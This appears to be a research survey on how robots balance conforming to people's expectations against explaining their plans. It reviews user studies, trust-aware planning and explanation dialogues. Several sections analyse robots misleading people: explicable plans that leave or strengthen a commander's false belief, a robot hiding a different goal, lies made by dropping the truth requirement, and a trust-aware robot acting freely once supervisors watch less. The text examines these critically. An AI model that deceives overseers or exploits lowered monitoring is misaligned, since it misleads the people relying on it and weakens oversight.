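The two ways of closing the gap still differ. Clearing debris to use the expected corridor changes the plan but not the commander's map. Driving through a passage that the commander thinks is blocked corrects the map. Driving down a corridor can do either, depending on what the commander believed beforehand.

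## How do people respond to explicable, balanced and explained plans?

A planner can calculate how much effort the robot needs to conform or explain, but researchers need experiments to find out how people react. Chakraborti and colleagues tested MEGA's plans in a game in which 27 people played the commander of a search-and-reconnaissance robot. The later book by Sreedharan and colleagues calls the MEGA paper's user studies "initial".

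### The game

Each player saw 12 maps, one at a time, each showing the robot's starting point, goal and planned route. The players knew the robot's map might differ from theirs. They had to decide whether the plan was optimal or merely good enough to reach the goal. If they weren't sure, they could skip to the next map or ask for an explanation, which consisted of changes to their map.

| What the player did | Points |
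|---|---|
| Judged the plan correctly | +50 |
| Judged the plan incorrectly | −20 |
| Asked for an explanation | −5 |
| Skipped the map | 0 |
| Accepted a plan that the robot could not execute | −400 |

The robot could in fact execute every plan. The researchers announced the last penalty only to discourage players from guessing. Each player received $10, plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their score.

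Players lost few points by asking for an explanation. A wrong answer left a player 70 points worse off than a right one, so asking was worthwhile when the explanation raised the chance of a right answer by more than about 7 percentage points. A player who asked for an explanation on all 12 maps and judged every plan correctly would have scored 540, exactly enough for the top bonus.

On six of the maps, players saw the robot's optimal plan. If they asked about it, they received at random a minimally complete explanation, a plan patch or a model patch. On the other six, they might instead see an explicable plan with no explanation or a balanced plan with a short one. Only three of those six maps had both alternatives.

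The numbers of cases were therefore very uneven. Chakraborti and colleagues report 382 cases that required explanations, 25 with balanced plans and 40 with explicable plans. The total is 447, although 27 players with 12 maps each would give only 324. The paper does not explain the difference.

### When players asked for an explanation

The players only partly behaved as the theory of model reconciliation assumes. If they had fully done so, they would have asked for an explanation whenever their map showed a better plan, and never otherwise.

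| Plan | Cases | On the player's map | Requests in theory | Actual requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's optimal | 382 | Looks suboptimal | Always | About 60% |
| Balanced | 25 | Looks suboptimal | Always | About the same |
| Explicable | 40 | Looks optimal | Never | About a third |

Explicable plans cut requests by almost half. The paper reports no statistical test of this difference. Even with only 40 explicable cases, a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance if every case were independent, but each player contributed several cases.

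The evidence on balanced plans is weaker. If players asked in 60% of 25 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The game's results don't rule out a moderate difference between balanced plans and the robot's optimal plans.

One would expect the two rates to be similar because players decided whether to ask before they received any explanation, and a balanced plan is optimal on the person's map only after the explanation. A balanced plan offers the person a shorter explanation, but the request rate can't show whether that helps. The 2019 version of the group's empirical study, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, which shares its main title with the paper that introduced the method, gives no further results on balanced plans. It describes them as indistinguishable from the human's point of view and useful mainly to the robot.

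### Does the size of the compromise matter?

The robot's plans become less efficient as their explanations get shorter, from optimal to balanced to explicable. Players made about as many requests with balanced plans as with optimal ones, and made fewer only when the plan was explicable. They seem to have reacted to whether the plan looked optimal, regardless of how much efficiency the robot had given up.

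The game could have encouraged this pattern, though. Players answered a yes-or-no question, so the same answer applied whether a plan seemed to waste one move or ten. The researchers also grouped the requests by type of plan, without reporting how much worse each plan looked than the best one on the player's map. A balanced plan can be much less efficient for the robot than an optimal plan and still look equally wasteful to the commander.

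A better test would vary only how wasteful the plan looks. If requests jumped as soon as the plan looked even slightly wasteful, people would be treating explicability as all or nothing. If requests rose gradually, a graded measure would describe people better.

### Unneeded questions and missing ones

Chakraborti and colleagues give two reasons why players asked about explicable plans. The scoring rewarded caution, and people are not perfect planners, so they may not have recognised that a plan was optimal. The instructions suggest another reason. Players knew that their map might be wrong, so a plan that looked optimal on it could still be poor in the real building, and it made sense to give up five points to check.

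In about 40% of the cases where the plan looked suboptimal, players didn't ask for an explanation. The 2019 study attributes this mainly to the limits of human inference. It found no sign that players asked less as the game went on, which might have indicated growing trust. But a player who knew the map could be out of date might have assumed from the start that the robot had a good reason for an odd route.

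The players also seemed to fall into two groups, one that asked readily about suboptimal-looking plans and one that didn't. With only 27 players, this split could be due to who happened to take part. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that a robot could learn the weight α separately for each user. But a low request rate is hard to interpret, because a user who rarely asks may trust the robot or may not have noticed that the plan looks wasteful. Only in the first case is it clear that the user doesn't need an explanation.

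They also propose adding the person's mental effort to MEGA's objective. In this game, even an explicable plan required effort, because the player still had to compare it with the alternatives.

### Do people understand the explanations?

The empirical study used the same game to find out whether explanations led people to the right judgement. It reports the same experiment, since the number of players, their ages, the balance of men and women and the scoring all match, and the 2018 version reports the same 382, 25 and 40 cases. The 2021 paper by Sreedharan and colleagues presents the results again, so all of these publications rest on one group of 27 people.

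Most players who asked for an explanation then judged the plan correctly. When they received a minimally complete explanation or a model patch, the right answer was always "optimal", so a player who just trusted the robot would also have been right. The plan patches are a better test of whether players used the explanation. On four or five of the maps (the text gives both numbers), the patch showed that the plan would work but not that it was the best available. The researchers counted "not optimal" as the right answer there, and players mostly gave it, which suggests that they were reasoning from the facts in the explanation.

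Sreedharan and colleagues left players who didn't ask for an explanation out of their analysis because those players may have pictured the building differently from the map on the screen. As a result, the study can't show how much better people judged plans with an explanation than without one. Most players agreed afterwards that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand, but there was no comparison group that played without explanations.

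### Do people explain things this way themselves?

Before the commander game, the researchers ran the study in which students corrected a teammate's map, mostly marking every difference unless told to be brief. That study had a different sample of 27 people, of whom 7 were women, 18 were men and 2 didn't give their details. The researchers excluded five who had misunderstood the instructions, which left 22. The commander game had 4 women and 22 men. The researchers don't report whether anyone took part in both studies. Any overlap would matter because both used the same 12 maps.

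Each student explained 12 plans. The researchers had predicted that students would leave out irrelevant details even without a length limit, but this was wrong. The students generally chose sets of facts that made the plan optimal on the teammate's map, rather than plan patches that showed only that it would work.

The study can't show that people naturally explain by correcting someone's model, because the researchers told the students to annotate the map and showed them how. The researchers acknowledge this, and they also asked the students what they thought of the method. Most students with no limit on length agreed that map corrections were necessary, but they were less sure that corrections were sufficient, and many added written notes.

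In some explanations, the students did more than correct the map. They compared the plan with specific routes the teammate might have expected, or worked out how much worse those routes would be. This could help people who have the right facts but misjudge the routes.

A few explanations also left out facts that the teammate could infer from seeing the plan succeed. This use of epistemic side effects works only if the robot has already carried out the plan.

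### Does surprise predict the demand for explanations?

*Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) argues that when people who generally trust a household robot ask for an explanation, its behaviour has probably surprised them, and they want to know why it didn't do what they expected.

*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) tested the link between surprise and wanting an explanation. These robots choose actions using their beliefs about the world, their desires (goals) and their intentions (the plans they have committed to). In one example, a user asks the robot to move cups from a table to the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table, but it opens the dishwasher first because it can't open it with its hands full.

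The 33 participants, all from academic institutions, read about kitchen tasks in which the robot did something unexpected. They rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation, giving 120 responses. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). For someone with a 50% chance of wanting an explanation, one more point would raise that chance to about 77%.

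Surprise predicts demand for an explanation, but people may want one without being surprised. If the researchers entered the ratings as 1 to 5, their figures imply that about 42% of people who were not at all surprised would still want an explanation, rising to about 89% at a rating of 3. This looks like a gradual rise, unlike the apparent threshold in the commander game, but the statistical method always fits a smooth curve, so it can't show whether there is a threshold. The confidence interval may also be too narrow, because each person gave several answers and the paper describes no adjustment for this.

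Participants also rated how useful they found six kinds of explanation.

| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness (1–5) |
|---|---|
| The key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key circumstances and an unnecessary action | 4.06 |
| An extensive account of the robot's beliefs | 3.88 |
| An extensive account of its intentions | 3.34 |
| Its high-level goal | 1.59 |
| A specific action | 1.53 |

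These ratings support the case for minimal explanations. In the dishwasher example, the only missing fact is a precondition of one action.

Wang and colleagues used the results to design a robot that decides when to explain its actions. For each action, it keeps a list of the actions the user expects next. If its next action isn't on the list, the robot explains it and adds it to the list, so it won't explain the same sequence again. This is far simpler than a full model of the human. Its weakness is that once the robot has explained a sequence in one situation, it treats that sequence as expected in every other situation too.

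### Failures and hypothetical questions

Wang and colleagues note that earlier studies found more demand for explanations after errors or unexpected behaviour than after routine success. In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?*, 186 participants watched 16 videos of seven types of situation, including successful interactions, errors and tasks the robot could not do. They indicated whether and how the robot should communicate, and the researchers used their answers to rank the situations by the need for an explanation.

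A robot's movements may not be enough to meet people's need for an explanation. *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020) describes an online experiment in which 372 participants watched a robot fail to hand over a cup that, unknown to them, was slightly out of its reach. The researchers varied how much the robot's movements revealed about the cause and whether it shook its head. Participants wanted an explanation in every version. When the robot shook its head without moving its arm, for example, they wanted to know why it had disobeyed. A planner that counts a movement as having informed the person may therefore be too optimistic, at least when the task fails.

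People also have questions about things the robot hasn't done. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) collected 1,893 questions for household robots from 100 participants, who responded to 15 videos and 7 written scenarios. Questions about how the robot would handle difficult situations and make sure it behaved correctly were less common, but participants ranked them as the most important for a robot to be able to answer. A robot can't answer questions about situations that haven't arisen by behaving explicably, or by giving a minimal explanation of its current plan, unless that explanation happens to include the relevant fact.

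### How a robot's appearance changes expectations

The explanation people expect may also depend on what the robot looks like. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three robots: a one-armed Toyota robot that looks little like a person, the small humanoid Nao, or Nadine, which looks very much like a woman. Participants wrote the explanation they would expect from the robot for each of ten household actions, producing 1,800 explanations in all.

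Most of the explanations attributed mental capacities to the robot, such as knowing, wanting or noticing something (64% for the Toyota robot, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine). People expected more of these explanations from robots that looked more human, but the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of 0.176), and the researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons. Participants were more likely to mention sensors or scanning when writing for the Toyota robot.

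Only two of the explanations explicitly mentioned something else the robot could have done, whereas model reconciliation requires an explanation to show that no alternative is better. This result may still be compatible with model reconciliation, because the actions were ordinary chores and participants had no reason to expect different ones. Kopecka and Such also point out that the explanation people expect may not be the one they would prefer or find most useful. They suggest that if a robot's human appearance leads people to overestimate what it can perceive and understand, it could correct that impression by using less human-sounding explanations.

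## What does the person believe afterwards?

When players of the commander game saw an explicable plan, they asked for no explanation about two-thirds of the time. In those cases the plan made sense to them, but they finished with the same wrong map they had started with. Players who received an explanation finished with a map that had fewer errors. This difference is the best reason for treating explicability and explanation as different goals.

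### The false belief behind an explicable plan

Suppose the robot in the rescue example climbs over the debris instead of clearing it, at the same cost of 5, and the commander sees only the robot's position. The robot goes where the commander expects. If the commander then sends a stretcher team down the same corridor, the team will find it blocked. If the robot had taken the detour and reported the debris, the commander would have sent the team another way.

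Clearing the debris would avoid this harm, because the building would then match the old map. The commander would be wrong only about the trip, which cost 7 instead of 2.

The climb is explicable only while the commander doesn't know about the debris. If a robot that conforms in this way corrects the commander's mistake, it therefore makes its own plan inexplicable.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati write in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* that explicable decisions "hide all misconceptions altogether" and that a plan can be "explicable for the wrong reasons". In their example, a supervisor asks a robot for a photograph of a swimming pool, and the robot takes the expected route, climbing over rubble. They then suppose that the robot's real goal was to relax by the pool. The same route is best for both goals, so the supervisor can't tell from the plan that anything is wrong. The definition of an explicable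 plan allows such cases because it is based on comparing the costs of plans, not the reasons for them.

Conforming can also strengthen a false belief. Suppose the commander thinks there is a 10% chance that debris blocks the corridor. The commander also thinks the robot would take the detour 90% of the time if the corridor were blocked, and 10% of the time if it were clear. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities:

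| What the commander learns | Probability that debris blocks the corridor |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| The robot took the corridor | About 1% |
| The robot took the detour and said nothing | 50% |
| The robot reported the debris, and the commander believes it | 100% |

The explicable plan makes the commander more confident in the wrong map. Even the silent detour, which looks odd, teaches the commander more.

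Minimal explanations leave false beliefs in place too, but even a minimal explanation corrects something, while an explicable plan may correct nothing.

The false-belief argument doesn't apply to all explicable behaviour. People expect a car to signal before it changes lanes because that is the convention, and a car that signals meets this expectation without anyone holding a false belief.

### Do behaviour and explanation share one objective?

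Persiani and Hellström (2025) take the opposite view in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*. They argue that interpretable behaviour and explanation share the objective of keeping the robot's model and the person's expectations as similar as possible. The robot can reduce the distance between the two by changing what it does or by communicating. If the distance is zero, the person fully understands the robot.

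There is a good case for this view. People need a model of a robot largely to predict what it will do. Persiani and Hellström include the robot's intended plan in that model, along with its beliefs and goal. If the commander expects the robot to take the corridor, and the robot switches from the detour to the corridor, its plan now matches the expectation. For prediction, it doesn't matter whether the plan or the expectation changed.

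Some behaviour also brings the person's beliefs and the robot's closer together. Clearing the debris makes the building match the commander's map. A robot that opens a door corrects an observer who thought it was locked, and a legible movement reveals the robot's goal. The shared objective describes all three cases well.

It describes climbing over the debris less well, because the climb matches the expected plan but leaves the commander's belief about the corridor wrong. Persiani and Hellström's own formula shows the problem. In their simplest case, the distance is

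−log P(beliefs and goal) − log P(plan | beliefs and goal)

P(beliefs and goal) is the probability the person assigns to the robot's actual beliefs and goal. The other term uses the probability the person would assign to the robot's plan if they knew those beliefs and that goal.

With the commander's probabilities from above, a known goal and natural logarithms, the distance is 2.4 if a robot that knows about the debris plans to take the detour, and 4.6 if it plans to climb over the debris. Reporting the debris before taking the detour reduces the distance to 0.1. By this measure, the commander understands the robot least when it does what the commander expects. Persiani and Hellström use the formula only to choose messages and don't apply it to explicable plans.

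Their experiment also tested only messages. Ten participants each saw 12 scenarios in which a warehouse robot described its plan one action at a time, and tried to guess which of three goals it had. When the robot began with the most informative actions, such as picking up certain objects or leaving by a certain door, participants guessed correctly 85% of the time after hearing a fifth of the plan. To do as well, they needed about half the plan when the robot described it backwards, and almost all of it when the robot started at the beginning. These results support choosing messages according to what the listener doesn't know. They can't show whether conforming to expectations achieves the same thing, since the robot never changed its behaviour.

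### Explaining once or conforming every time

The person's beliefs matter more when the same situation recurs. If explaining takes effort c once and conforming to the person's expectations takes extra effort d every time, the totals are equal after c/d repetitions, and explaining takes less total effort from then on.

*Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi and Sreedharan, 2021) gives the costs of expected and optimal plans for four office tasks. The next table adds an invented cost of 20 for explaining the optimal plan.

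| Task | Expected plan | Robot's optimal plan | Extra cost each time | When explaining becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a marked point | 8 | 6 | 2 | 11th time |
| Bring coffee to a room | 12 | 6 | 6 | 4th time |
| Bring coffee, on a different map | 17 | 8 | 9 | 3rd time |
| Take coffee from one room to another | 500 | 19 | 481 | 1st time |

This calculation assumes that the person remembers the explanation. If they remember it from one occasion to the next with probability r, the robot has to repeat it a fraction 1 − r of the time, and the long-run average cost of explaining is c(1 − r) per occasion. For the first task in the table, this is less than the cost of conforming only if the person remembers more than 90% of the time.

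For an earlier explanation to help, the same person also has to be there and the fact has to still be relevant. A robot waiter that meets new customers every evening would have to explain its route to each of them.

### Changing the room

Designers can avoid this problem by changing the environment. Sreedharan and colleagues return to the restaurant where customers expect the robot to pass between two tables, although it has to go around them. The designer can put barriers in any of six places, which gives 64 possible arrangements. The algorithm weighs the one-time cost of the barriers against the robot's travel costs and how inexplicable its route is.

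The algorithm chose no barriers when the robot had to serve a customer only once, but two when it had to serve the same customers ten times. With two barriers, the roundabout route became completely explicable.

The barriers show customers that the way between the tables is closed, which is true, so they work like a permanent explanation that new customers can also see and nobody has to remember. They don't make the expected route any easier for the robot. In other places, a designer might do that instead, for example by moving the tables apart. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that design changes can be expensive and may limit what the robot can do. In the extreme case, a robot locked in a cage is perfectly explicable but can't do anything useful.

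Their calculation also allows for people getting used to odd behaviour. Each repetition counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so ten odd trips count for about 6.5 times as much as one, and the total can never exceed ten times. Conforming, however, adds the same amount to the plan's cost every time. Over a long enough period, it is therefore better for the robot to follow its own optimal plan, say nothing and let people get used to it. The researchers assumed that surprise fades; they did not measure it. A customer who stops noticing the detour may never learn the reason for it.

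### Earning trust with a wrong map

In Zahedi and Sreedharan's framework for trust-aware planning over repeated interactions, a supervisor has one of several levels of trust in the robot and watches it less often as trust rises. A perfectly explicable plan raises trust by one level. An inexplicable plan can lower trust if the supervisor is watching, but trust still rises if the supervisor isn't watching and the robot completes the task. The planner therefore chooses explicable plans while trust is low and more efficient ones later.

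In a simulated rover task with four trust levels, the planner conformed to the person's expectations at the lower three levels and followed the rover's optimal plan at the highest. When trust started at the lowest level, the planner's expected long-run cost was about 179, compared with 416 for a rover that always conformed.

The researchers also recruited 79 people, almost all of them students, to supervise a simulated office robot for ten rounds. In each round, participants could watch the robot and stop it if necessary, or earn extra points by labelling images. Their map differed from the robot's. One group had the trust-aware robot, which conformed at the two lower trust levels and followed its optimal plan at the two higher ones. The other groups had a robot that always conformed, one that always followed its optimal plan, or one that chose between the two at random.

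By the last round, average trust in the trust-aware robot was 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 for the random robot and 0.39 for the one that always followed its optimal plan. Both differences were statistically significant. Trust in the robot that always conformed grew fastest, though not significantly faster than trust in the trust-aware robot.

Total cost, including the time participants spent watching, averaged 156 for the trust-aware robot and 3,170 for the robot that always conformed. Most of this difference probably came from the task in which the expected plan cost 500. Participants got that task when their trust was highest, so the robot that always conformed incurred this cost repeatedly.

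The groups were also small. The researchers excluded everyone who had watched three rounds or fewer, and their statistics imply that about 52 people remained, only ten of whom had the robot that always conformed. The test statistic they report for the cost difference is larger than their published averages and standard deviations would produce, though the difference would probably still be significant with the smaller value.

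None of the participants received an explanation, so the robot never corrected their maps. The trust-aware robot earned their trust by acting as if the wrong map were right, then used that trust to follow plans that the map didn't support. This worked partly because participants watched the robot less as their trust grew. From the other three groups' data, the researchers estimated that participants watched 72% of the time at the lowest trust level and 23% at the highest.

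The framework counts a plan as perfectly explicable whether the supervisor expected it from the start or came to accept it after an explanation. It also assumes that no information carries over from one task to the next, so explaining loses its main advantage in repeated interactions. Zahedi and Sreedharan leave open whether people care how a plan became explicable.

### Does an explanation have to be true?

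In model reconciliation, every change to the person's model has to agree with the robot's model, M^R. Chakraborti and Kambhampati argue that if designers remove this requirement, the same method produces lies. A lie may deny something that is in M^R or invent something that isn't, and it can be shorter than any true explanation. Designers could also remove the requirement that the plan be optimal for the robot. The method could then persuade people that a bad plan is the best one available.

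Chakraborti and Kambhampati emphasise that a robot wouldn't lie like this by accident, because someone would have to program it to. The one exception they mention is the ordinary minimal explanation, which leaves out facts, including corrections to mistakes the planner has identified in the person's beliefs.

Persiani and Hellström score a message by how much closer it brings the person's model to the robot's, and a message that names an action outside the robot's plan scores minus infinity. They don't need a separate requirement that messages be true, because a lie already fails at the goal of making the person's model accurate. A designer whose goal is to make the robot's plan look right has to add that requirement.

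### Lying for the greater good

Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk whether it was acceptable to mislead a teammate if this helped the team. Participants imagined a two-member team searching a building after an earthquake. Of these participants, 49 judged a human misleading another human, 50 judged a robot misleading a human, and 48 judged a human misleading a robot. They rated their agreement on a five-point scale.

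The scenarios covered three kinds of behaviour:

- **Shaping beliefs.** One teammate gives the other false information to influence where they search. Participants were split between agreeing and disagreeing that this was acceptable. Their answers changed little with who was misleading whom, or when they learned that the teammate would probably find out.
- **White lies.** One teammate gives a short, false explanation of a route in place of a longer, true one. Participants were more favourable to this, and about 60% approved when the listener was a robot. When the teammate was likely to find out, the positive attitude disappeared unless that teammate was a robot.
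- **Changing the surroundings.** One teammate changes the building so that the other has to take a less efficient route. Participants were ambivalent about doing this to a human, but about 60% approved of doing it to a robot.

People tended to be clearly for or clearly against misleading a teammate. Their answers were almost the same whether a human or a robot misled the human, and about 10 percentage points more favourable when the robot was misled.

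The researchers also asked about an explanation that was true but played no part in choosing the plan. When both teammates were human, more than half of participants approved of it and only 15% objected. Approval was higher when either teammate was a robot.

The study probably overstates how far people would accept being deceived. Participants judged each lie as the person telling it or as an onlooker, never as the person hearing it. The deception also worked in most of the statements they rated, which may have encouraged them to agree. *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2019) reports the same experiment and adds that, in the belief-shaping scenario, the teammate could have sent the correct information instead. The lie's advantage was that it might be shorter.

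Both papers compare these lies to doctors' practice of withholding the truth for a patient's benefit. Support for that practice has fallen over time. A placebo works only while the patient trusts the doctor, so each discovered deception makes the next less effective. Patients also know roughly what role a doctor plays, whereas people working with robots have no such shared understanding. In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that designers should either avoid deception or get people's consent in advance, and should show that it brings benefits over many interactions.

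### Can a robot mislead without saying anything?

The planner that sends the robot over the debris has both models, which together show that the commander is wrong. It chooses the corridor because of that mistake. Arguably this is still not a lie, because the robot asserts nothing. It drives to its destination, and the commander draws any conclusion about the corridor. The robot didn't cause the mistake either, and a busy commander may be better off without another message.

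This reply is right about lying, but people can be misled without hearing anything false. A robot that can give someone a true belief by opening a door can also give someone a false one by driving down a corridor, and a designer who counts the first effect should count both. The survey by Chakraborti and colleagues mentions work that reverses the idea of explicability to hide a robot's intentions. That would be impossible if people learned nothing from what robots do.

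Whether silence is wrong also depends on what the other person is entitled to expect. Chakraborti and Kambhampati cite *Chester v Afshar* (2004), in which a British court held a surgeon liable for failing to mention a 1–2% risk of paralysis. The patient didn't have to prove that she would have refused the operation if she had known. A commander who relies on a robot to explore a building has a similar claim to hear about a blocked corridor, especially if other people may have to use it. An owner has a much weaker claim to be told that a robot has trouble moving around if it adjusts the blinds instead of breaking the light bulbs.

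If the commander is too busy for an explanation, the robot can also climb over the debris as expected and send the correction once the commander has time to read it. The commander would then know that the robot had taken a worse route than necessary, but would have the right map before sending in the stretcher team.

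## What if the person's model is unknown or the robot's is wrong?

A robot can climb over the debris and correct the commander's map later only if it knows what is on that map. When MEGA and later planners calculate the trade-off between conforming and explaining, they assume that the robot knows the person's model, that the robot and the person share a vocabulary, that the person reasons as well as the planner, and that the person's model should move towards the robot's. When one of these assumptions fails, the robot's choices change.

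### When the robot doesn't know what the person believes

Suppose the robot can't tell whether the commander has already heard about the debris. A silent detour looks 2 units worse than necessary to a commander who hasn't heard, and clearing the debris from the corridor looks 3 units worse than necessary to one who has, so neither route is explicable in both cases. If p is the probability that the commander knows, the expected inexplicability is 3p for the corridor and 2(1 − p) for the detour. The corridor is therefore less puzzling on average only when p is below 0.4.

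Once the robot reports the debris, it is on the commander's map and the detour is the best route, whatever the commander knew before. Uncertainty about the person's model is therefore a bigger problem for conforming than for explaining, because an explanation can remove the uncertainty, while an explicable plan has to make sense despite it. MEGA's scale may then have no explicable end, since there may be no plan that makes sense without an explanation in every model the person might hold.

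In Sreedharan and colleagues' approach, the robot starts with one list of facts that the person certainly believes and another of facts that the person may or may not believe, each with a probability. If there are k uncertain facts, there are 2^k possible models. The robustness of an explanation is the total probability of the models in which it makes the plan optimal. They call an explanation conformant if it makes the plan optimal in all of the models, which gives it a robustness of 1.

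The planner needs to check only two of the possible models. The first is the hardest for the robot, in which every uncertain precondition applies and no uncertain benefit does. If the plan works in this model, it works in all of them. The second is the easiest, which allows the most alternative plans. If no plan is better than the robot's in this model, none will be in a model that allows fewer. The search for an explanation proceeds as before, except that each step corrects both models.

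A conformant explanation may tell people things they already know. In one rescue example, the robot is unsure about four of the commander's beliefs, so there are 16 possible models. The conformant explanation contains three facts, including that the robot needs its hands to clear rubble, which the commander already knew. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that redundant information can annoy people and reduce their trust.

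To avoid this, a robot can give a conditional explanation, asking what the person believes and then explaining only what is missing. However, Sreedharan and colleagues treat asking a question as the same burden as stating a fact, so asking is worthwhile only when the answer could spare the robot from explaining several facts. A question can also reveal the fact it asks about. In their example, the robot asks whether the commander is aware that a path has collapsed, which informs a commander who wasn't aware.

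### Starting without any model of the person

Ho and Tran (2022), in *On Model Reconciliation*, studied a robot that knows nothing about the person's model and has to discover the differences through dialogue. In each round, the robot sends its plan and a proposed explanation, and the person gives one of four replies:

- The plan is now as good as any other, which ends the dialogue.
- Some of the corrections are redundant because the person's model already agrees with them.
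- The plan wouldn't work, for a reason that the person names.
- The person has a cheaper plan, which they describe.

When the person describes a plan that seems better, the robot tests that plan in its own model, finds out why it fails, and offers that reason as the next correction. It tries shorter explanations before longer ones.

In one example, block a is on top of block b, and the goal is to have b on top of a. The robot's plan has four steps: lift a off b, put a down, pick up b and stack it on a. The person thinks the last step is enough. The robot replies that it must be holding b to stack it, so the person adds a step for picking up b. The robot then points out that it can't pick up a block with another block on top, and the person accepts the original plan. The person's model still has an error about lifting one block off another, but neither side notices because the robot's plan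 is now optimal in both models.

Ho and Tran tested the system on 12 problems, with six kinds of error introduced into the human's model and a program playing the person. The dialogues took between one and seven rounds. The length of the explanation had surprisingly little effect on the number of rounds, and one with 41 facts took only three. The explanations matched those from earlier systems that knew the human's model in advance. Ho and Tran describe their system as slower than those, although on one Rover problem it took 10 seconds, compared with 570 for the original search through models. The slowest dialogue took over an hour, almost all of it spent on planning.

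A real person would have to do much of that planning. The method assumes that the person finds an optimal plan in every round, identifies exactly which fact is missing, and answers truthfully. Players in the commander game often failed to question plans that looked suboptimal on their maps, so real people's replies would be less dependable than the method assumes.

Dialogue also changes the trade-off. MEGA requires the length of an explanation before the robot acts, but a robot that starts without a model of the person learns that length only by giving the explanation. Conforming doesn't have this problem if the robot has already learned from people's labels which actions look odd.

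### When the two have no common vocabulary

An explanation that consists of facts is useful only if the person understands the terms. Sreedharan and colleagues point out in their book that many modern systems develop internal representations that may not translate directly into human vocabulary. A robot that learned to navigate from camera images might avoid a corridor because of a pattern of numbers that doesn't correspond to "debris" or any other word.

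One remedy is for the robot to learn a translation into concepts that people use. The book describes using those concepts to build an approximate model of only the situation in question, and testing possible explanations through sampled trials. The translation may be wrong, so the robot also has to estimate its confidence in the explanation. If the existing concepts can't express the reason, the robot needs new ones.

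Even a robot with named objects can have this problem. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that uses a language model to match a user's words with the names in its database. The database listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes mistook for a bag. When the researchers added a small dictionary of unusual names, the accuracy of explanations for blocked actions rose from 78.8% to 92.4%.

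MEGA's formula counts the facts in an explanation, which is reasonable if they are all about equally hard to convey. But one fact that requires a new concept could be much harder to convey than ten that don't. Conforming to people's expectations may then be the only practical choice, because a robot can take the corridor they expect without having a word for it.

### When the person has the right facts but reaches the wrong conclusion

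A commander with a perfect map can still misjudge which route is shortest. Suppose the robot's route has length 7, and the commander thinks another route, of length 9, is shorter. The robot's plan is perfectly explicable by definition, so model reconciliation returns an empty explanation. The commander is still puzzled.

The robot could help by adding up the two routes section by section, which would show the commander what follows from facts they already have. This is an explanation in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't bring the commander's model closer to the robot's, because the two models already match. MEGA would count it as zero facts, although it takes time to give and effort to follow.

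The small cost margin that some planners allow for imperfect reasoners doesn't help here, because it is meant for someone who tolerates a little waste, and this commander thinks the best plan is wasteful. Sreedharan and colleagues also suggest considering several of the best plans as ones the person might have in mind. This would help more, since the commander's preferred route would probably be among them, but the planner would still need a way to correct the commander's arithmetic.

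Conforming to a person's expectations also changes when the person can't work out the best route. The robot should then take a route that looks sensible at a glance, even if it isn't optimal in either its own model or the person's.

### Can a language model stand in for the observer?

The robot could describe its plan to a language model and ask how an observer would see it, instead of building a model of the person. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested this idea in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, using the versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo available in late 2023.

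Researchers wrote 20 situations covering five settings and four kinds of behaviour: explicable, legible, predictable and deliberately ambiguous about the goal. One question is whether an observer who doesn't know why the Fetch robot tucks its arm would find this explicable. A study with 100 people, 20 for each setting, confirmed that ordinary readers could answer the questions correctly.

The language models also did very well, until the researchers changed details of the situations. In one variation, the robot has a label on its head reading "Not a Legible robot", in print too small for the observer to read. The label can't affect what the observer thinks, so it shouldn't change the models' answers. In another, the observer has only a blurred view of the robot and so can't judge its movements. The models' answers were so sensitive to such changes that Verma and colleagues concluded the high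 scores on the original questions had created an illusion of understanding.

Both models are now several generations old, so their failures may not apply to current ones. High scores alone wouldn't show that a newer model avoids these failures, since these two models also had high scores. The newer model would have to pass the altered versions as well.

More recent studies have used language models for an easier kind of judgement. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had people and language models rate explanations of an agent's behaviour, and both groups preferred the new method's explanations to the alternatives. In the assistive-robot study, Besch and colleagues compared a language model's marking of the robot's answers with a researcher's and found close agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). These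 results suggest that a language model can help assess the text of an explanation, which is a different task from predicting what a particular observer can see and how they will interpret it.

### When the robot is mistaken

A robot can explain only what it believes, and Sreedharan and colleagues note that its model "need not be the ground truth". Suppose the robot's sensors mistake a hanging plastic sheet for debris in a corridor that the commander's map correctly shows as clear, so the robot reports debris and takes the detour. The explanation passes every test in model reconciliation because it makes the detour optimal on the commander's map, but it does so by replacing the commander's true belief with a false one.

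Conforming works better here. The robot enters the corridor expecting a cost of 7, but finds nothing to clear, so the actual cost is only 2. The commander's expectation was evidence about the building, but none of the planners that weigh conforming against explaining would choose the corridor for this reason, because they treat the expectation only as something to satisfy or correct.

A person's expectations can also be evidence about their goal. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot's optimal plan uses some poor-quality leaves at the bottom of the cupboard, but the user wants good tea and didn't think to mention it. The user, who doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders, suggests a plan in which it fetches a ladder, climbs it, takes the good leaves and makes the tea.

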